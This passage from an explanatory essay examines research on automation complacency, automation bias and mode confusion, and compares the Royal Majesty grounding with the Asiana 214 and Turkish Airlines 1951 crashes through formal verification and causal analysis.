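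Studies of actual accidents also distinguish attention from understanding. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2019), in *Factors that Influenced Airplane State Awareness Accidents and Incidents*, discuss 18 earlier events in which pilots apparently lost track of their aircraft's attitude, or of its speed and height. Confusion about the autopilot or autothrottle was a recurring factor, but each event had between six and 11 factors. In some events, the monitoring pilot knew that the other pilot was making the wrong control inputs but did not intervene. In all but one, the crew probably could not see the horizon or the ground. Asiana 214 would have been unusual in this group because it happened on a clear day with the runway in sight.

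### Complacency in the laboratory

The cockpit studies provide little evidence about what happens when a system works well for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people flew a simplified simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for faults. The routine missed some faults, which the participants were supposed to catch themselves.

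For some participants, the routine caught the same share of faults throughout, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the faults it missed. The researchers called this "complacency". When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the faults very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

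The Royal Majesty's crew had a similar experience. Their GPS's reliability varied during the period of chopping, then became much steadier after the company moved the antenna. The experiment suggests that people should become worse at noticing a failure once reliability steadies.

But judging by the experiment, the Royal Majesty's officers should have done better than they did. Participants detected faults well when monitoring was their only task, and a ship's officer in open ocean may have little else to do for hours. The difference is probably that the faults were visible on the participants' screen, whereas the ship's console showed nothing wrong. To catch the fault, the officers had to check another instrument, such as the Loran-C receiver.

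The situation of the pilot flying Asiana 214 was closer to the experiment. He was controlling the aircraft's path by hand while relying on automation for another task, much as the participants did. The instructor's situation was less similar because his main job after 500 feet was to monitor.

The participants also expected faults, since finding them was part of the task, whereas the Royal Majesty's officers did not expect any on an ordinary voyage. People may well miss rare failures more often outside a laboratory than they did in the experiment. The experiment also lasted only two hours, so it provides little evidence about habits that take months to form.

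### Automation bias

Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working. *Automation bias*, a term from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, is relying on an automated cue instead of looking for other information. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not indicate it, or to follow a wrong instruction from the system despite better evidence.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some students had only instruments, and others also had an automated aid that was highly reliable but imperfect. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it and they knew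 the instruments were accurate.

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues reported similar errors in a simulator experiment with 25 airline pilots. A false message warned of an engine fire while the other indications remained normal, and every pilot who received it shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

This research is more relevant to the Royal Majesty than to Asiana 214. The ship's radar map wrongly showed it on its track, and the second officer believed the map despite a missing buoy, red lights and white water. On Asiana 214, the displays showed the correct airspeed, but the crew did not use it in time.

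The false memories may also help explain the chief officer's puzzling testimony that Loran-C and GPS had nearly agreed on the last afternoon. Like the pilots who remembered further signs of a fire, he might have remembered a confirmation that he had only assumed. Nothing in his testimony proves this, but it would mean he could have been sincere even though he was badly wrong.

The comparison is unfair to the ship's officers in one respect, because the students knew that their instruments were right and that the aid might be wrong. The second officer did not know which of his sources was more reliable, and he had seen senior colleagues rely on the map without trouble. His trust in the map may have been a reasonable inference from misleading experience, which is harder to call a bias.

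### Whether the words explain anything

Some researchers doubt that terms like "complacency" explain accidents at all. One of them is Sidney Dekker, who also co-wrote the analysis of the Royal Majesty that criticized the NTSB for listing what the officers should have done. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, call complacency a *folk model*, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They make three objections:

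- It replaces one label with another, when it should break a broad idea into parts that researchers can measure.
- Nobody can prove it wrong.
- People extend it to situations it was never meant to cover.

To illustrate the first objection, suppose an accident investigator writes that the ship's officers failed to notice the drift because they were complacent. If that failure is the only evidence of complacency, the explanation is circular. "They lost situation awareness" is also circular if it means only that they did not know where the ship was.

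The word "complacency" also has a moral meaning, which the laboratory findings do not depend on. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, a page in an aviation safety reference, defines it as self-satisfaction combined with unawareness of danger. Parasuraman and colleagues measured neither. They found that people detected fewer faults under one condition than under another, which would be just as true if every participant had been anxious and conscientious. An investigator who cites the experiment as evidence that a crew was self-satisfied is stretching the result in the way Dekker and Hollnagel describe.

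Their objection is weaker against the experiment itself, which had a comparison group and a measurable result, could have come out the other way, and found a condition in which the effect disappeared. But the experiment does not show what changed in the participants, and calling the change "complacency" does not explain it. They may have looked at the gauges less often, or looked just as often and taken in less.

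Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 to this paper and an earlier one by Dekker and David Woods, Sarter's co-author. They defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure each concept through behavior, physical signs and people's own ratings. They answered the charge that nobody could prove the concepts wrong by arguing that predictions made with a concept such as workload can be wrong, although the concept itself is not a statement of fact.

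Their most important claim is that these concepts are distinct from performance, because otherwise they would just be new names for the outcome. Asiana 214 partly supports this. The instructor was aware of the low speed 11 seconds before he added thrust, so he performed badly despite his awareness. The FAA test pilot in the 787 misunderstood the autothrottle but kept his aircraft safe because he was watching the speed.

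However, the reply did not defend complacency, which was the main example in Dekker and Hollnagel's paper. Trust is related to complacency, but a pilot can trust an autothrottle completely and still check the airspeed. The reply is therefore more convincing as a defense of measuring awareness than of explaining accidents by complacency.

De Winter and Eisma revived the criticism of situation awareness in 2024 and cited findings by Bakdash and colleagues that its measures do not correlate well with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) accuses them of cherry-picking and says the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" the criticism. That second claim is too strong. The reply showed that researchers can measure situation awareness, but how well the measurements predict what people do has to be settled with data, and a weak correlation would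 matter.

### A measurement that could separate the two views

Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring the supposed cause before anything goes wrong. They could record how often each pilot checks the mode and airspeed during normal flight, test what the pilot knows about the mode, and ask how much the pilot trusts the system. They would then introduce a silent mode change and record who noticed.

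A simple model shows how much the checking rate alone could explain. If a pilot checks the mode display at random, on average *r* times a minute, the chance of at least one check within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At one check a minute, a pilot would have about a 15 percent chance of looking during the ten seconds when a green box surrounds a new mode, and about a 69 percent chance of looking during the roughly 70 seconds that HOLD was on the Asiana displays before the instructor added thrust. One check a minute is only an illustration, but an experiment could measure each pilot's real rate.

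Dekker and Hollnagel would be largely right if checking rates and knowledge accounted for who missed the mode change, because "complacency" would then add nothing to a description of what people did and knew. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would have the better case if ratings of trust or awareness still improved the prediction after allowing for checking rates and knowledge.

A pilot who rarely checks a system is not necessarily complacent. Checking every few seconds on a system that almost never fails would take attention from things that fail more often. To call a pilot complacent, researchers would first have to decide how often a sensible pilot should check, without knowing who had missed the mode change.

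Such an experiment would need many pilots because it can properly surprise each one only once. After the first silent failure, the pilot will be looking for another. To reliably tell a group that misses the change 50 percent of the time from one that misses it 80 percent of the time, researchers would need about 40 pilots in each group. The Sarter and Woods study and the 747-400 study each had 20 pilots in total.

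## The two accidents compared

Analysts can look for mode confusion without putting anyone in a simulator. Asaf Degani, who wrote the book chapter on the Royal Majesty, and the computer scientist Michael Heymann describe one method in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). They model the machine as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. They model the user's belief about the machine in the same way, usually with fewer states. Then they run both models through the same events and look for points where the user's belief doesn't match what the machine is doing.

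Each event changes the pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* is the machine's state and *b* is the state the user believes it is in. Many differences between *m* and *b* are harmless, because the user does not need to know everything the machine is doing. The analyst therefore decides what the user must know for the task, such as whether anything is controlling the speed, and counts a pair as an error only if *m* and *b* differ in that respect. The method also finds events that the machine responds to in a way the user does not expect, and responses the user expects but the machine cannot make.

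### Where belief and machine parted

Three states are enough to describe the Royal Majesty's receiver and autopilot: good satellite positions with no alarm, bad positions with an alarm, and dead reckoning with no alarm. The officers' belief had only two states, because they relied on the alarm to know when the positions were bad. During chopping, the alarm kept their belief in line with the machine's state. When the cable failed for good, about an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the machine entered the third state and the officers' belief did not change. This single step created the mismatch, and nothing the officers noticed before the grounding corrected it.

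The Royal Majesty's officers knew what DR meant, so noticing the letters might well have been enough to correct their belief. If they plotted on the hour and had read the whole screen each time they copied down the position, they would have seen DR at 14:00, less than an hour after the failure, when the ship was about 0.4 nautical miles from its supposed position.

Degani notes in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* that the same technique also works for the link between two machines. The autopilot's model of the GPS receiver became wrong at the same step as the officers' model.

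Asiana 214 needs more steps. The table asks what would hold the speed if nobody touched the thrust levers again.

| Event | What would actually hold the speed | What the pilot flying apparently believed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft descends in vertical speed mode | The autothrottle | The autothrottle |
| He selects FLCH SPD | The autopilot, using pitch | The autothrottle |
| He disconnects the autopilot | Nothing, unless he follows the flight director | The autothrottle |
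| He pulls the levers to idle, and HOLD appears | Nothing, unless he follows the flight director | The autothrottle, once he lets go |
| Speed falls below 124 knots | Nothing, because wakeup does not work in HOLD | The autothrottle, by adding thrust |

The pilot's belief was already wrong at the second step, but the error was harmless because the autopilot would still have held the speed. It became dangerous when he disconnected the autopilot, about four seconds before HOLD appeared. A more prominent HOLD would therefore have appeared slightly after the danger began, but still more than a minute before impact.

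The clearest difference between the two accidents is that the Royal Majesty's officers knew what DR meant, while the pilot flying Asiana 214 did not know the consequence of HOLD. Neither the officers nor the pilot saw these indications, but reading HOLD might not have helped the pilot, because he believed the autothrottle was always working.

Boeing's later software largely removes the disagreement in the last row by changing the machine instead of the belief.

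The right-hand column comes from interviews after the crash, and an analyst who already knows how an accident ended can easily choose a belief that fits the outcome. The method is more convincing when someone applies it before an accident, using beliefs taken from manuals and training.

### Searching every sequence by computer

A real autopilot allows far too many sequences of events to check by hand. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) used a computer to search all of them for a small part of an airliner's autopilot. This technique, called *model checking*, was already common in computer hardware design.

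The example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for leveling off smoothly, which disarmed the function that would stop the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This canceled the leveling-off mode, so nothing remained to stop the aircraft at 5,000 feet. The captain noticed as it passed that altitude and leveled it off at about 5,500 feet.

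Rushby described the pilot's belief as a single rule, that the function, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The program then tried every order of events. It took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary late-1990s computer to find the sequence that had surprised the captain, in which the pilot arms the function, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot changes the climb rate.

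Two other researchers had already proposed a repair for this problem after examining the autopilot's logic by hand. When Rushby added their repair to the model, the program found a new mismatch, and fixing that exposed another. After a further change, the machine's behavior finally matched the pilot's beliefs about it in all seven remaining states. Similarly, Boeing's version 17B of the 777's software improved the low-speed protection but could reduce thrust that a pilot had just added. A search like Rushby's might have found that fault too, if the model had included a pilot pushing the levers by hand.

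Rushby also modeled a pilot who sometimes forgets whether the function is armed, which produced many mismatches. These stopped mattering when Rushby added a light that showed the true setting and had the pilot check it before every action, because the pilot could then always predict what the action would do.

That remedy fits neither accident well. The ship's officers went more than a day without doing anything that required them to check the receiver's mode. The pilot flying Asiana 214 selected 137 knots about five seconds after HOLD appeared, but checking the display would have helped only if he had understood it. Rushby acknowledged that the method leaves out attention problems and the difficulty of recalling the right knowledge when it is needed. The method can identify design features that could mislead people, but it can't estimate how often they will.

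Later researchers have tried to narrow that gap or apply the method elsewhere. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the search with simulations of how pilots and automation behave over time. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied the method to systems that drivers use. They found 52 transitions that failed at least one test of whether the system made its state clear to the driver. These transitions need further checking, since many may be harmless in practice.

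### A third case: Turkish Airlines 1951

Two accidents are too few to tell which shared features matter and which are coincidental. A third accident involved a Boeing autothrottle, like Asiana 214, and began with a technical fault, like the Royal Majesty grounding. On February 25, 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometers short of the runway at Amsterdam. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

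The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to the left radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground. During the approach, it gave a height of −8 feet when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet, and did not flag the reading as an error. The autothrottle, which used that altimeter, entered a mode called "retard flare" when the aircraft began its final descent with its flaps extended. This mode normally reduces the engines to idle just before touchdown, below 27 feet. The autopilot was using the right radio altimeter, which was working, and continued to follow the glideslope to the runway.

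Air traffic control had kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet until it was above the glideslope, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time. The crew therefore wanted idle thrust, and nothing seemed wrong for more than a minute. The autothrottle should have added power after about 75 seconds, when the speed reached the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet. Instead, the engines stayed at idle, and the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glideslope while the pilots were occupied with the landing checklist. The stall warning came 24 seconds later, at about 460 feet and 107 knots.

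The display had shown the word RETARD throughout. In his *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* for the Dutch Safety Board, Dekker (2009) points out that the 737 uses this word for two modes. One is the landing mode. The other reduces thrust for a descent, after which the autothrottle can protect against low speed and a pilot can move the levers by hand. A pilot who fully understood both modes could still have read RETARD and assumed the wrong one was active. In Degani and Heymann's terms, one label covered two states that required different actions from the pilot.

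Dekker argues that the crew had to notice a "non-event", because the warning sign was that the aircraft did not stop slowing down. This explains the first 75 seconds well, but it explains less completely the next 24, when the speed display showed an increasingly abnormal value and the box around it began to flash. The Dutch Safety Board said it was unclear why nobody noticed the speed in that period, though it thought the checklist had distracted all three pilots.

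The crew knew the left altimeter was faulty, because they had talked about it. Boeing's manuals for pilots did not explain that the autothrottle depended on that altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. Dekker suggests that the crew may have thought that using the right autopilot protected them. He presents this as a possibility in his summary, but as their actual belief in his findings. The summary's more cautious wording is better, since the pilots died and the evidence does not settle what they were thinking.

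### A takeover that the autothrottle reversed

Within a second of the stall warning, someone, probably the first officer, tried to take over by pushing the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain then took control, and the first officer apparently let go. The autothrottle was still on, and it pulled the levers back to idle in about a second. One of the pilots disconnected it, but the levers stayed at idle for several more seconds. Nobody applied full thrust until nine seconds after the warning, about six seconds before the aircraft hit the ground.

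By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and recovery needed an estimated 500 to 800 feet. The crew had begun to take over in time, since the Dutch Safety Board's simulator tests showed that they could have flown on if they had applied maximum thrust immediately after the warning and kept it there.

When the instructor on Asiana 214 pushed the levers forward, the engines delivered the thrust he wanted as fast as they could. On the Turkish flight, the crew's false belief affected both the delay before the takeover and the takeover itself, since they would have expected the levers to stay where they put them. The confused handover between captain and first officer also mattered, because a pilot who kept a firm hand on the levers could have overcome the autothrottle.

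| | Royal Majesty | Asiana 214 | Turkish 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lapsed | Satellite positions | Automatic speed control | Automatic speed control |
| What triggered it | A loose antenna cable | The pilot flying's mode selection and lever movement | A false altimeter reading, as the descent began |
| How it was shown | A one-second chirp, then SOL and DR on a small screen | HOLD on both pilots' displays | RETARD on both pilots' displays |
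| How long it lasted before takeover | About 33 hours | About 70 seconds | About 100 seconds |
| Independent evidence | Loran-C, water depth, lights, a missing buoy | Airspeed, lever position, approach lights | Airspeed, lever position, the raised nose |
| Time from takeover to impact | About 5 minutes, steering only | About 7 seconds | About 15 seconds from the first push, 6 from full thrust |
| Did anyone know the mode existed? | Yes, the officers knew what DR meant | Yes, but the pilot flying misunderstood HOLD | Probably, as a landing mode; the manuals did not explain how it could start early |

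The two aircraft were in trouble for less time than the times before takeover suggest, because their speed was below target for only 24 to 28 seconds before anyone moved the levers.

### Which shared features survive

Adding the Turkish flight rules out several explanations that seem plausible from San Francisco alone. Technical faults started the other two accidents, so a pilot need not trigger the mode change. Fatigue is not a common factor, since investigators found no sign of it on the Turkish flight and the NTSB ruled it out on the ship. Both air accidents happened on training flights, but on the Royal Majesty the more experienced officers missed the false position too. Nor were all three crews ignorant of the mode, because the ship's officers knew about dead reckoning.

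In both accidents, the new mode at first produced results the crew wanted or expected. The Royal Majesty's map kept showing the ship on its track, and Asiana 214 needed to slow down. By the time the mode began to cause harm, the mode change was no longer recent, and no new event drew anyone's attention to it.

In all three accidents, one part of the automation also depended on a condition that another part, or the pilot, no longer met. The Royal Majesty's autopilot needed satellite positions but was receiving estimates. Asiana 214's autothrottle was in a mode that left speed to be controlled by pitch, but the pilot was using pitch to stay on the path to the runway. The Turkish aircraft's autothrottle was carrying out a landing while its autopilot was still flying the approach. No single message made the mismatch clear to any of the crews, because each display named a mode without stating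 its consequence.

In both accidents, other instruments also showed the problem in time, but nobody used them. This similarity has limited significance because investigators can usually find some neglected evidence after an accident.

All three cases also ended badly, so they can't show how often the same features are present when nothing goes wrong. For the Turkish accident, however, the Dutch Safety Board found six similar incidents in which the crew switched off the autothrottle and continued safely. Two happened to the same aircraft on the two days before the crash, and the other four became known afterwards.

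The pilots on the two earlier flights intervened in time, although they could not have learned from the accident and their manuals explained the fault no better. In the four other incidents, the aircraft was already on the glideslope in a stable approach, where idle thrust would have looked wrong almost at once. This fits the idea that the early period of apparently normal behavior makes such a mode change dangerous. But six incidents are a small sample, and some of the later crews may have heard about the crash.

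### Necessary but not sufficient

The six safe flights suggest that a crew can misunderstand its automation and still avoid an accident. For the Royal Majesty, a formal causal analysis allows a more careful test of the role of misunderstanding. *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues, 2003), a draft from the University of Bielefeld in Germany, applies why-because analysis to the facts in the NTSB's report.

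In this method, analysts ask whether one event, B, would have happened without another, A. If not, A was a necessary factor in B, and they connect the two with an arrow. The draft states this rule backwards in one place, evidently by mistake. Repeating the test produces a graph that leads from the grounding back to its causes.

Near its top, the graph shows that the ship was 17 miles off course because the autopilot was steering by false positions and every check that could have corrected the error had failed. The failed checks were the equipment's own, the crew's, and the depth alarm, which was set to 0 meters. The crew's unawareness of dead-reckoning mode appears lower down, as one of several reasons the officers did not compare their instruments properly.

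That position probably understates the importance of the officers' false belief about the GPS, which also shaped how they interpreted evidence from outside the ship. The chief officer took a radar echo for the BA buoy partly because it matched the map, and the second officer thought the radar might have missed the next buoy. An arrow from the false belief to the failed visual checks would be easy to defend.

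Husemann and colleagues concluded that the NTSB's statement of probable cause was incomplete. Even on a generous reading, it did not cover the depth alarm, and it did not mention the cable, although the ship would have stayed on course if the cable had held. The criticism is logically correct, but the board never meant its statement to list every necessary condition. Other shipping companies would learn less from the fact that the cable came loose than from the failures that let a loose cable put a ship aground.

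The same test can show what the misunderstanding contributed to each accident. The middle column of the table shows each case without the misunderstanding, and the last column shows each case with the misunderstanding but with something else changed.

| Accident | If the crew had known the mode and its consequence | If they had not known, but one other thing had been different |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Almost certainly no grounding | Probably no grounding if the depth alarm had been set to 3 meters |
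| Asiana 214 | Very probably no crash | Probably no crash if the instructor had added thrust within 7 seconds of noticing the low speed |
| Turkish 1951 | Very probably no crash | Probably no crash if the crew had applied and kept full thrust at the stall warning |

On this evidence, misunderstanding was probably necessary for each accident but not sufficient for either. Cox gives further evidence that it was not sufficient. Many of the Boeing 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed did not realize that the autothrottle could become dormant, but they had evidently flown the aircraft safely.

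The middle column is less certain than the claim about the cable, because it depends on what people would have done with better knowledge. The crew that lost GPS in the Red Sea knew they were relying on estimated positions and still ran onto coral. Misunderstanding the mode is therefore not necessary for a grounding in general, only for the way the Royal Majesty's happened. The Royal Majesty's officers had a much easier remedy than the Red Sea crew, because they had a working Loran-C receiver above the chart table.

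Calling a factor necessary does not establish who was to blame. Husemann and colleagues separate the causal claims in the NTSB's conclusions from "deontic" ones, which concern what someone should have done. For example, the board's finding that the officers monitored the GPS poorly combines the claim that they did not notice dead-reckoning mode with the claim that they should have. Lützhöft and Dekker disputed the NTSB's account, objecting to explanations based on what the officers ought to have done. They could accept the first claim as part of the explanation and still reject the second.

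A necessary cause of an accident does not have to explain the whole delay before takeover. At San Francisco, the instructor took 11 seconds to add thrust after he noticed the low speed, although he already suspected that the autothrottle was not working. On the Turkish flight, nobody applied full thrust until nine seconds after the stall warning made the danger obvious. The autothrottle's unexpected pull on the levers explains the start of that delay, but the levers stayed at idle for about six seconds after a pilot switched it off.
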